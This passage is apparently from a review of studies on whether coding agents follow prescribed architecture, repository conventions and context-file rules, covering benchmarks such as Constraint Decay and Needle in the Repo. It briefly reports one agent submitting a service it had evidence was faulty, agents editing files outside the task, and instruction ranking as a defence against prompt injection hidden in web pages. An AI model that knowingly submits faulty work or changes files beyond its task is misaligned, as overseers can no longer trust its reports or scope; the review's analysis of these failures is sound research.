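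Requiring a database makes the task harder partly because it adds work. When the prompt doesn't mention storage, an agent can keep all articles in program memory, where they are lost when the server stops. The test procedure never restarts the server, so such a program can still score 100%. With PostgreSQL, the agent also has to write a schema, a connection and a query for every operation. Average output per run doubled from about 13,000 tokens with no requirements to 26,000 with all three. The study therefore doesn't separate the difficulty of following a rule from the difficulty of writing the larger program it requires. This distinction has little practical value for a team that needs its data to survive a restart, because that team can't use the easier program.

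How much a requirement appears to lower scores also depends on the order in which requirements are added. The 16 tasks that all the main models attempted form the same sequence in each of four frameworks: no requirements, then the layers, then PostgreSQL as well, then the ORM as well. On these tasks, the eight stronger combinations lost an average of 15 points when the prompt added the layers, 16 more with PostgreSQL and about 5 more with the ORM. The layers therefore lowered scores almost as much as the database when they were added first. Their effect is probably smaller in the overall comparison because many of those pairs already include a database, and when a server's queries already fail, fewer passing assertions remain that the layers could break.

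These averages also combine very different results. With the layers, MiniMax-M2.5's scores rose slightly in both harnesses, but GPT-5.2's fell by 29 points. Adding the ORM lowered the scores of seven of the eight combinations, by up to 22 points, but raised GPT-5.2's by 21. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming an ORM gave GPT-5.2 clearer guidance on how to access the data. But each of GPT-5.2's scores comes from only four tasks, with at most twelve runs, so chance could also account for much of the rise.

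### Most of the structure was there

Nearly all of the fall in scores came from servers that returned wrong replies or did not run, rather than from agents forgetting rules when they received too many. Dente and colleagues recalculated the scores without the structural checks, so a program that ignored the layers or used the wrong database still got credit for the assertions it passed. The average fall was then 28 points instead of 30.

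With all three requirements in force, some runs by GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next violated them and failed a structural check, which lost each model between 5% and 8% of the points it had earned. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 lost no points this way. This comparison cannot detect violations in servers that passed no assertions, because they had no points to lose.

The checks themselves are lenient. The architecture check requires separate directories for at least three of the four layers, and it rejects any import from a lower layer into a higher one. It doesn't reject imports that skip a layer. Take these two lines:

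```python
# in routes/articles.py: the prompt forbids this, the check accepts it
from data.articles import find_article

# in data/articles.py: the check rejects this
from services.ports import ArticleStore
```

The first is the shortcut that let the shop's customers read each other's orders. The second is what Martin's clean architecture recommends, where the data layer imports an interface that the services own. The study calls its design "Clean Architecture", but the prompt tells each layer to depend on the one below, which is ordinary layered architecture. An agent that followed Martin's version could therefore score zero.

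A project passes the ORM check if it lists SQLAlchemy as a dependency, even if all its SQL is written by hand. So the results show that agents usually created the right directories, avoided upward imports and used the right database, but not how often a route bypassed the services.

### Nearly right almost everywhere

MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands had the best result with all three requirements. It passed 78.6% of the assertions, but its pass@1 was only 8.3%, which corresponds to one perfect run out of twelve (four tasks with three runs each).

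The two figures are compatible because pass@1 counts a run only if all 291 assertions pass. If each assertion had an independent 99% chance of passing, the chance of passing them all would be

0.99²⁹¹ ≈ 0.054

or about 5%. To get a perfect run three times out of four, an agent would need 99.9% on each assertion.

Failures come in clusters because later requests rely on earlier ones. If login returns no valid token, every request that needs one fails too, and a server that doesn't start fails every assertion. If assertions were independent, a server with a 78.6% chance of passing each one would essentially never pass all 291, but one of MiniMax-M2.5's servers did. For illustration, if one of the twelve servers was perfect, two never started and the other nine passed 94% of the assertions, the average would be close to 78.6%, although most of the servers had only a few faults.

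The same multiplication appears in simpler tasks. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measures how often models satisfy every instruction in a growing list. Each added instruction multiplies that rate by a roughly constant factor, between 0.721 and 0.977 depending on the model. Most models can satisfy every instruction 90% of the time only when given one or two, while the best, GPT-5.5, can do so with about six. The researchers explain this decline without assuming that the instructions conflict.

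That arithmetic explains a low pass@1 but not the 30-point fall in the share of assertions passed. That share is an average, and the 291 assertions are the same at every level, so a fall means the same endpoints are working less well.

### Wrong inside the right layer

Dente and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify two models' failed runs in Mini-SWE-Agent, based on the last steps of each run, the test results, the server logs and the structural check reports. Qwen3-Coder-Next had failed 194 of 240 runs, and MiniMax-M2.5 had failed 28 of 48. About 71% of each model's failures were logic errors, in which the server started and had the right routes but behaved incorrectly. The server failed to start in 12% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs and 21% of MiniMax-M2.5's. A broken structural requirement was the main cause of two of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures (1%) and none of MiniMax-M2.5's.

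Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 137 logic errors, 25.5% were queries that ran but returned the wrong data, 21.2% were crashes in the database or ORM code, and 22.6% were authentication faults, mostly from misreading the prefix in front of the login token. One researcher labelled a sample of 50 errors by hand without seeing GPT-5.2's labels, and their labels matched on 49.

A wrong query can be hard to see. This invented one belongs in the data layer and is meant to list every article with its number of favourites:

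```python
# data/articles.py
query = (
    select(Article, func.count(Favorite.user_id))
    .join(Favorite)
    .group_by(Article.id)
)
```

The file is in the right directory, imports nothing from a higher layer and uses the required ORM. But `join` keeps only articles that have at least one favourite, so a newly published article is missing from the list. Replacing `join` with `outerjoin` fixes this. A test that publishes an article and then lists all articles would expose the fault, but a check of the imports would not.

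Database errors make up a large share of all errors, yet requiring an ORM lowers performance only slightly. Dente and colleagues explain that the ORM comparison starts from programs that already use a database. An agent working without an ORM makes its mistakes in handwritten SQL instead of in ORM calls.

Half of MiniMax-M2.5's 20 logic errors involved a single Fastify default, which rejected POST requests with an empty body. Three more were wrong queries and three were database crashes. The paper names database faults as the leading cause for both models, but for MiniMax-M2.5 that is true only if the Fastify errors are excluded.

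### Framework differences

All eight frameworks had to serve the same API and pass the same tests, so the researchers could also compare them directly. The averages below cover GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-235B in both harnesses, across all levels of requirements. The last two columns show two of the six combinations of model and harness.

| Framework | Average assertions passed | GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent |
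|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 51.4% | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| Koa | 50.7% | 85.0% | 66.4% |
| Flask | 49.3% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| aiohttp | 38.4% | 64.3% | 48.0% |
| Fastify | 31.7% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| Django | 25.4% | 66.5% | 32.1% |
| FastAPI | 24.2% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| Hono | 18.5% | 15.9% | 54.0% |

Dente and colleagues attribute the differences to how much a framework does implicitly. Express, Koa and Flask do little beyond what the programmer writes out. Django finds parts of a project by their names and locations, and FastAPI derives its validation from type declarations. In the shop, for example, the declaration `order_id: int` makes FastAPI reject a request for order "abc" with its own error message before the shop's function runs. If the specification prescribes a different message, the agent has to override this implicit default.

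The explanation fits the averages better than it fits the individual models. GPT-5-mini did quite well with Django and badly with FastAPI, while Qwen3-Coder-Next did the reverse. Hono came last even though its interface is about as small as Express's. The researchers suspect that models have seen few examples of the adapter that Hono needs to run on Node.js. The harness also matters, since Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 63.1% with FastAPI in Mini-SWE-Agent but only 28.9% in OpenHands. A team can't infer from these numbers that its own model will have trouble with FastAPI. In the October 2026 BaxBench run, generated FastAPI code worked for nearly all the backends, though those backends are much smaller.

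### Adding a feature to existing code

Software work rarely starts from an empty directory, so Dente and colleagues also built 20 tasks from existing code. They took five public implementations of Conduit, all with layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and deleted one or more features, such as all the code for comments. The deletions ranged from 161 lines in 2 files to 2,604 lines in 46. The prompt contained the OpenAPI specification and one sentence asking the agent to add the missing feature. The agent had to work out the project's conventions from the remaining code.

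| Model | pass@1, Mini-SWE-Agent | pass@1, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 16.7% | 13.3% |

The other models attempted each task three times, but GPT-5.2 attempted each only once, so its scores are 10 and 11 successes out of 20. Changing the harness more than tripled GPT-5-mini's score.

Dente and colleagues present these tasks as evidence that the difficulty is not limited to new projects. The results show that the agents often failed to restore a feature correctly, but not that the project's structure was the reason, because the same tasks were not tested without layers or a database. The researchers also didn't run the structural checks here, reasoning that the existing code already implies the requirements. An agent could therefore have put the comments feature in one large file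 and still passed.

### When the rule itself breaks

A smaller experiment did find models breaking the dependency rule they were given. Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, asked three models to write a book-lending service with a hexagonal architecture, in three files. The domain layer, which holds the business rules, had to be pure Python with no outside libraries, and a separate infrastructure layer handled the database. To tempt the models into importing a storage library directly into the domain, Slater also told them that the domain logic was too slow and required an in-memory cache. A careful programmer would define an interface for the cache in the domain and implement it outside.

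Slater's measure, the "Architectural Violation Rate", is the percentage of generated programs in which a domain file contains a forbidden import. Each model produced five programs, published in December 2025:

| Model | Programs with a violation | Average logical lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 5 | 241.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 of 5 | 224.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 5 | 91.4 |

Llama 3 8B imported either the database class or libraries such as `urllib3`, which sends web requests, into the domain. It also left much of the service unwritten, with comments in place of the logic. In one program it replaced the database connection with a two-second pause. Its code still got the best score on a standard maintainability index, because the index gives shorter programs higher scores.

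Claude 4.5 Sonnet's one violation was importing `time`, a module that comes with Python. The prompt banned external libraries, so the import arguably broke no rule, and Slater calls it minor. Excluding this import, only Llama 3 8B broke the architecture.

With only five programs per model, a model that broke the rule 45% of the time would still produce five programs with no violations about once in twenty tries. Slater concludes that open-weight models are the ones at risk, but concedes that the cause may be Llama 3 8B's size, since it is far smaller than the other two models. The results of Dente and colleagues favour that explanation, because MiniMax-M2.5 is also open-weight and lost no points to structural checks. Slater's pipeline only parsed the programs, so the study doesn't show whether the ones with clean imports worked.

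The API tasks require layers and a database, and nothing in them rewards breaking the layers. In Slater's prompt, the quickest way to meet one demand is to violate another, as often happens when a team is under pressure to make something faster. Good compliance on the API tasks therefore doesn't guarantee good compliance on prompts like Slater's.

### Guidance that helps and hurts

These falls don't necessarily contradict Canedo's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 adhered to an architecture much better when it had a description of it, because the two experiments measured different outcomes. Canedo scored mainly whether the code had the prescribed structure, while Dente and colleagues scored mainly whether it returned the right replies. Telling an agent to separate its layers can make it do so while also giving it more places to make mistakes.

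Canedo's service also lacked the requirement that hurt results most. It kept all its data in memory and used no outside packages, so the agents never had to write a query or call an ORM. It had no behavioural test suite comparable to the 291 assertions either, so a fall in correctness could have gone unnoticed.

The agents passed more assertions when the prompt left out the architecture requirements, but their programs might have had no layers and no lasting storage. For most teams, leaving the requirements out would therefore not solve the problem. When teams plan tests for a prompt that prescribes a database, the queries deserve the closest attention, and a passing import check does not show whether they work.

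### One familiar API and older models

The main limit of *Constraint Decay* is that all 100 tasks use a single API, RealWorld. It was designed to be implemented in many frameworks, and public implementations are easy to find, so the models had probably seen some in training. This may have raised scores more on tasks without architectural requirements than on tasks with them, and more for popular frameworks than for rare ones. With a service whose rules were unfamiliar, scores could fall at a different rate as requirements are added.

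The range of models is also narrow, with no Claude or Gemini model, and GPT-5.2's scores are erratic, dropping from 78.2% to 27.1% with two requirements and recovering to 48.0% with three. Dente and colleagues warn that the size of the effect is uncertain, though they consider its direction robust. Their conclusion that agents are reliable for rapid prototyping seems generous, because even without structural requirements the eight stronger combinations failed more than a fifth of the assertions on average.

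No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from the second half of 2026. The nearest later evidence is the July 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had difficulty with whole services even though they could choose any structure. Because of that freedom, the results can't show whether newer models still perform worse when layers and databases are required.

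Guo and colleagues also gave an agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, more information than Dente and colleagues had allowed. The agent could submit its unfinished service to the hidden tests and received a report of whether it passed or whether the build, the start-up or the tests had failed. It completed 7 of 56 services, up from 2. In one run, it stopped after nine failed attempts and submitted a service despite having evidence that it was faulty.

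## Do agents respect the structure already present in a repository?

Most software changes add to existing code, and often nobody has written down how that code should be organised. Suppose the shop's developers ask an agent to let customers cancel orders, but don't give it the table of allowed imports. The agent has to work out from the code that routes call services and never import `data`. It also has to notice that `services/orders.py` already checks who owns an order, and that each file is named after the thing it handles. If it writes a second ownership check, every behavioural test can still pass, but the two checks may disagree once someone changes only one of them.

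A repository's code shows what earlier developers did, but not which of their choices they meant as rules. Agents also faced this problem in Dente and colleagues' tasks with deleted features, but the researchers didn't check the structure of the resulting code.

### Twenty-one small repositories

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark of 21 small C++ repositories, called probes, each with a request for a change. Every probe is designed to allow two plausible ways to make the change, one that fits the existing structure and one that takes a shortcut, and the request doesn't mention the difference. Ten probes involve a single change. The other eleven involve a series of changes, each building on the code left by the previous one, and the evaluation covers the final code.

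A solution must pass each probe's hidden behavioural tests and hidden structural checks. The researchers tested 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models once on every probe, for a total of 483 attempts. In twelve configurations, the model only answered prompts. In the other eleven, it worked as an agent that could read the repository but not run commands, so it could not compile or test its code.

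### One filter, two parsers

Case 021 shows how a probe works. Its repository can already filter items, and it has a module that validates filters. The request is to accept a filter typed on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. An agent can split the text into names and values and pass them to the existing validation, or it can write a second parser. In simplified form, with invented names:

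```cpp
// Reuses the existing path
Filter FromInline(const std::string& text) {
    return ValidateFilter(SplitPairs(text));
}

// Part of a second parser
if (name == "priority") {
    filter.priority = std::stoi(value);
}
```

Both versions accept the example. But `std::stoi`, which turns text into a whole number, reads `3x` as 3, so the second parser would accept `priority=3x` even if the existing validation rejects it. The team also has to update both places when it adds a field.

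The structural check searches the code outside the validation files for signs of a second parser. It rejects any use of `std::stoi` or `std::isdigit`, as well as a function called `ParseInlineFilter` that appears alongside filter field names and several of the existing error messages.

### Easy and hard probes

On average, a configuration solved 36.2% of the probes. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both working as agents, each solved 12 of 21 (57.1%), the highest score. Agents averaged 45.0%, compared with 28.2% for models that only answered prompts. The success rate was 53.5% on single-step probes and 20.6% on multi-step ones.

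Zhu and colleagues assign each probe to one of nine dimensions of maintainable code. The table shows how many of the 23 configurations solved each probe:

| Dimension | What the change should preserve | Single-step probes | Multi-step probes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Changeable data has a clear owner | 23 | 4 | 58.7% |
| Change locality | A small request needs few edits | 10, 18 | 5 | 47.8% |
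| Side-effect isolation | Logging and similar effects stay out of core logic | 21 | 1 | 47.8% |
| Testability | Tests can control time and randomness | 21 | 8, 2 | 44.9% |
| Extension structure | New behaviour needs no special cases in central code | 19 | 0 | 41.3% |
| Reuse | Existing logic is not rewritten | 0 | 22, 0 | 31.9% |
| Interfaces | Interfaces stay narrow and interchangeable | 2 | 10 | 26.1% |
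| Responsibilities | Each component keeps to its own job | 7 | 0 | 15.2% |
| Dependency control | Modules depend only on what they need | 2 | 0 | 4.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with architectural requirements, above all controlling dependencies and separating responsibilities. The only two successes on dependency control came from GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, working as agents.

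This ranking is fragile because each dimension has only two or three probes. Almost every configuration solved one of the reuse probes and none solved the other two, so a different choice of probes could have put reuse at the top or bottom. The researchers treat the ranking as a description of this benchmark, not a general estimate.

The gap between single-step and multi-step probes is more consistent. In seven of the nine dimensions, more configurations solved each single-step probe than any multi-step one. Part of that gap is unavoidable because a series of changes gives an agent more chances to break something.

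### Right behaviour, wrong structure

The 483 attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both the tests and the structural check | 175 | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the structural check | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests, passed the structural check | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 42 | 8.7% |

Behavioural tests alone would have accepted 239 attempts, but 64 of those, more than a quarter, had the wrong structure. The paper's text gives the figure of 64, while its table of results by probe lists only 32 such attempts. 64 is more likely to be right, because with it the five outcomes add up to 483.

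The 36.2% success rate doesn't measure how often models respect structure, because nearly two-thirds of the failures (194 of 308) were programs that didn't build, or that misbehaved without breaking the structural check. Working agents can normally compile and run their code, which would have revealed the build errors and might have revealed some of the wrong behaviour, so the benchmark probably underestimates how many of their changes would work. It is less clear whether running the code would have improved the structure, since a program with two parsers can still run correctly.

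None of the 23 configurations solved Case 021, but for most of them a second parser can't have been the only fault. According to the paper's text, four other probes account for 54 of the 64 structural failures. That leaves at most ten for Case 021, so at least 13 configurations failed its behavioural tests or didn't build.

### How the attempts failed

Zhu and colleagues read the failed attempts and describe five recurring patterns. In the first, the model duplicates logic or builds a parallel path instead of using the existing code. The second parser is an example of this.

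In the second, code crosses a boundary between components. One probe requires a function that hands a packet of data from one module to the next. In 15 of 23 attempts, the program passed all its tests, but this function also validated or enriched the packet, which was the receiving module's job. The figure of 15 comes from the paper's text; its table lists 11.

Other models chose a suitable abstraction but didn't finish implementing it. In a probe about sorting, the sorting stage was supposed to receive a narrow view of the data instead of the whole buffer. Four configurations created the view but connected it wrongly, and eight produced code that didn't compile. In the fourth pattern, which occurs in multi-step probes, a program works at first and a later change breaks it. In the fifth, the model writes core logic that reads the current time or generates a random value directly, so a test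 can't substitute a fixed value.

These categories come from reading examples. The researchers did not count how many failures belong to each.

### Who decides what the right structure is?

The probe with the most structural failures is also the most debatable. It starts with a function `add` for whole numbers and, over three steps, asks for versions that handle other number types. These are two ways to do it:

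```cpp
// One definition per type
int    add(int x, int y)       { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }

// One definition for all types
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

The structural check accepts only a general definition of `add`. According to the paper's text, 17 of 23 configurations wrote a separate definition for each type and passed every test, though the table shows 13. Zhu and colleagues correctly object that each new type then requires another definition. The starter code also hints at the general solution, because the main program calls `add` with all four types from the beginning.

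But four one-line functions are easy to read, and they reject arguments nobody planned for, whereas the general version would also join two pieces of text. An agent that adds a second definition next to the first is arguably following the existing code. Without this probe, the share of attempts with correct behaviour but wrong structure falls from 13.3% to 10.2%, so the finding doesn't depend on it.

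The checks are also weak because they match text. A second parser that read numbers with `std::from_chars` and had a different function name could pass the checks described above, while a harmless use of `std::isdigit` would fail. The sorting probe's check looks for names such as `SortView`. The researchers tried each check on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and adjusted it until it separated them. They report no attempts by human developers, so it's unclear how often an experienced programmer would choose the intended design.

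### Finding code and then not using it

Duplicated logic also appears in real repositories. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five established Python libraries in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* Each task describes the behaviour of new functions but doesn't name the internal library functions that the reference solution calls. The researchers counted how many of these internal functions the agent's code also called.

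Each of the 75 tasks is a chain of five requests. On the first request, the agents read at least part of 76% to 91% of the functions they were meant to reuse, depending on the model and harness, but called only 53% to 81%. GPT-5.6 Terra in Mini-SWE-Agent, for example, read 86% and called 62%. So the agents often read the relevant code but wrote something else instead of calling it. Over all five requests, the best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in the OpenCode harness, missed 24.3% of the library's functions, and Qwen3.7-plus missed about half.

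Not all of these misses are mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions, and an agent would lose credit for reaching the same result through an existing function that the reference didn't use. The researchers also removed the libraries' tests and version history, where a developer might look for the right function.

Their measure of duplication is stricter. It counts an existing function as rewritten only if the new code doesn't call that function but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing function calls. By that standard, 9% to 21% of the first submissions rewrote at least one existing function.

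### Files the task never mentioned

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents read and change beyond the requested edit. The study came out in October but tested models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three harnesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Working in copies of 115 Python repositories, the agents completed missing functions, moved functions between files, deleted files, and ran or tested existing functions.

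The most frequent fault concerned which files an agent read. It occurred in 22% to 33% of the tasks where the agent had to complete a function, and in up to 98.5% of those where it had to run or test one. The paper presents this as a failure to understand dependencies, but the measure also counts agents that read more files than a predefined list contains, so the percentages include thorough agents as well as careless ones.

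The researchers read the logs and found that some agents completed a function without opening the files it depended on. Others moved a function and missed files that used it. In the shop, the second mistake would be moving `get_order` out of `services/orders.py` without updating the import in `routes/orders.py`.

Agents rarely edited unrelated files when completing functions, doing so in at most 3.2% of tasks. In the worst combination of model and harness, the rate rose to 21.5% when agents moved or deleted code, and to 30% when they only had to run or test it. The harness made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed unrelated files in 30% of the run-and-test tasks in OpenHands, 11% in smolagents and 2% in Agno. Do and colleagues attribute the 30% rate to a file tool in OpenHands that combines reading and writing, so an agent can write when it only needs to read.

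Stray scripts were most common with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left files nobody had requested in 79% of the run-and-test tasks. Most agents are allowed to write temporary test scripts. Leaving one behind is a minor fault, but someone has to notice and delete it.

Agents preserved public interfaces much better. No combination changed a function's signature (its name and inputs) in more than 4.5% of tasks. The tasks made this fairly easy, since the agents received each function with its signature in place and had no reason to alter it. Still, the result suggests that agents seldom damage the part of a function that other code depends on most directly.

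Limiting what the agent could do reduced faults more than giving it rules alone. Do and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of rules, such as to inspect relevant files first, but its average fault rate across eleven measures hardly changed, going from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. When they then selected rules and specialised tools to suit each task, including a tool that can edit only the body of one function, the rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3%.

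### Requirements from code review

A project's developers often state their design rules only when reviewing a change. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected 1,787 of these rules from past reviews in six open-source projects and linked them to 495 reported issues. In Django, for example, a function that locks a file should catch only the error for a file that is already locked, because catching every operating-system error would hide other problems.

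In two Python projects, agents from 2025 produced changes that passed the tests for 70% to 77% of the issues. Between 36% and 43% of their changes broke at least one constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting the constraints, with an association of at most 0.12 for any agent on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three language models decided by majority vote whether each change met its constraints, and human experts agreed with 80.8% of the verdicts they sampled. Yu and colleagues also found that some changes written and approved by the projects' developers broke the constraints. They don't report how many, so we can't compare the developers' rate with the agents'.

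*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the judges with runnable tests. It contains 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories. Each task has one set of tests for the fault and another for a constraint taken from a real review. In one task, saving unsupported data must raise an error, and the constraint requires the error message to name the data type.

The agents first worked without seeing the constraint. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each met it in more than half of the repairs that fixed the fault, with GPT-5.5 at 54.6%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, met it in 20.8%, but it fixed so few faults that this percentage is based on about 48 repairs.

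An agent can't always infer such a requirement from the code. He et al. took constraints from reviews in one set of repositories and built tasks around them in others, so the new repository may not contain an example to follow. When the prompt stated the constraint, GPT-5.5 met it in 70.5% of its working repairs. Some of its earlier failures were therefore probably due to missing information, but it still sometimes broke the constraint after being told about it.

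### Following the nearest example

Newer models are very good at copying conventions that are clear from the surrounding code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in October. The agents added an endpoint to a small web service for managing projects and their tasks, and were told to follow the existing code's conventions. The researchers varied six choices that the tests left open, such as whether to return identifiers as numbers or text, and whether a route reports an error itself or leaves that to a central handler.

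With no existing endpoints to copy, all four models preferred the same option for each choice. When all six existing endpoints did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. In four real repositories, all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify handled errors the same way as nearby code.

Agents followed existing code less reliably in other choices. In the same repositories, they copied the existing way of wrapping responses in 148 of 210 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in one Go repository.

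Nearby code influenced agents far more than similar code elsewhere. The new endpoint dealt with tasks. Agents chose the less usual option in 347 of 360 trials when only the three existing task endpoints used it, but in 13 of 360 when only the three project endpoints did.

Agents' choices were hard to predict when the examples were mixed. When two of the three task endpoints used the less usual option, agents chose it about half the time. For one choice, GPT-6 Sol went from using the less usual option 0 times out of 15 to using it all 15 times when a different pair of files contained it.

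These are small coding choices, and the study included no dependency rules. But the results fit those of *Needle in the Repo*. In that study, nearly every configuration solved the probes whose starter code already showed the right path, but none solved several probes that required the model to find or build that path. The results here also suggest that if the shop's existing order routes read the database directly, an agent adding a route to cancel orders will probably do the same.

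## Do written project rules make agents follow the architecture?

An agent that has only the code to go by can't tell a rule from a habit. Many teams therefore write their rules in a context file. The shop's developers might write this `AGENTS.md`:

```
# Order service

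## Where things are
- `shop/routes/`: web requests and responses
- `shop/services/`: business rules, including who may view an order
- `shop/data/`: database access
- `shop/entities/`: plain objects such as `Order`

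## Dependency rules
- Never import `shop.data` in `shop/routes/`.
- Only `shop/data/` may import `sqlalchemy`.
```

The first part maps the directories, and the second gives two dependency rules. Such files are now common. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

The context file is only text that the harness adds to the model's input. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Claude Code inserts the file into a user message right after the system prompt, prefaced by an instruction to follow it exactly, and that Codex CLI uses a similar message without the emphatic wording. The repository's code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a sentence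 hidden in a web page can't redirect an agent. A rule in the context file should therefore carry more weight than the same sentence in a code comment.

Automatic loading also ensures that the rules reach the model. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents worked in projects that kept their rules about AI contributions in a policy file. The agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs.

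### Following instructions without solving more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) reported the first large test of whether context files help agents complete tasks. The researchers built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written a context file, and added 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of issues from popular Python projects that have no such files.

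The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file that a language model had generated from the repository. On the 138 new tasks, they also attempted them with the developers' own file. The table compares the results for each type of file with the results for no file. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the files had no effect.

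| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300 from SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | 20% |
| Generated | 138 new | −2 points | 0.37 | 23% |
| Developer-written | 138 new | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to 19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, and a gain of 2.4 points is about three more solved tasks per agent. But the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

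The agents nevertheless followed concrete instructions well. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. With a context file, agents also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

These two findings are compatible because success meant only that the tests passed, and a route that bypasses `services` can pass the same tests as one that calls it. A context file could therefore make every agent follow the layers without changing the success rate.

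Gloaguen and colleagues didn't measure how often agents obeyed dependency rules, and their results for `uv` don't show that agents would obey them. An agent that has to run a command anyway can easily run it with `uv`, whereas a dependency rule can require it to write an extra function in another layer.

Agents with a context file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without one, even though eight of the 12 developer-written context files contained an overview of the code. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with one, because it searched for the context file and read it again, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its input.

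A smaller experiment with newer models also found no gain from context files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, from three Python repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no context file, 55.6% with the whole file in the prompt, and 55.6% with a set of topic pages it could open when needed. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% in the same conditions.

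With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri's reading of four runs that nearly passed is more informative. In one, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation step but made a mistake in it. In another, it correctly identified from the code which rule to enforce but connected the check wrongly. A context file wouldn't have prevented either mistake. A third agent retried a request after a login token had expired, when the task required refreshing the token beforehand. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of pattern rather than missing knowledge, though a project could write down such a preference.

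One file did change how an agent worked, by warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with it. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, and the result comes from a handful of tasks in one repository.

### Are prohibitions the most useful rules?

Dependency rules are mostly prohibitions, and Ghimire and Damian cite a study that found prohibitions the most helpful kind of rule. That study, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, another set of Python bug fixes.

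The researchers wrote 18 rules and tested them on 35 tasks, removing one rule at a time. Without "do not refactor unrelated code", the success rate fell by 20 percentage points, or seven tasks. It fell by 8.6 points without the rule against new dependencies and by 5.7 without the rule against changing unrelated files. The researchers classed only these three rules, all prohibitions, as helpful. Every rule they classed as harmful required the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style.

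The evidence for individual rules is thin. A rule counted as helpful or harmful if it changed the result by more than five points, which is only two tasks out of 35. Only the 20-point effect was individually significant, and Zhang and colleagues say it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. A rule's effect also depended on which other rules were present. When the agent received only the rule against installing dependencies, it failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved, which put that rule among the three worst in that test.

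The content of the rules may not have mattered much. On 58 tasks of medium difficulty, the agent solved 50.0% without rules, 63.8% with carefully chosen rules and 63.8% with rules drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues suspect that any list of sensible rules makes the model work more carefully. When they compared types of rules, the agent's success rate was lowest with rules about architecture, at 53.4%, but the differences between types were not significant.

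This study also measured whether the tests passed. Its results are weak evidence that the rule "never import `shop.data` in `shop/routes/`" won't harm a team's bug fixes, and they don't show how often an agent would obey the rule.

### Adherence within one session

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) directly measured how often agents obey a rule that a program can check in every function. The context file required each new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, in two TypeScript web projects.

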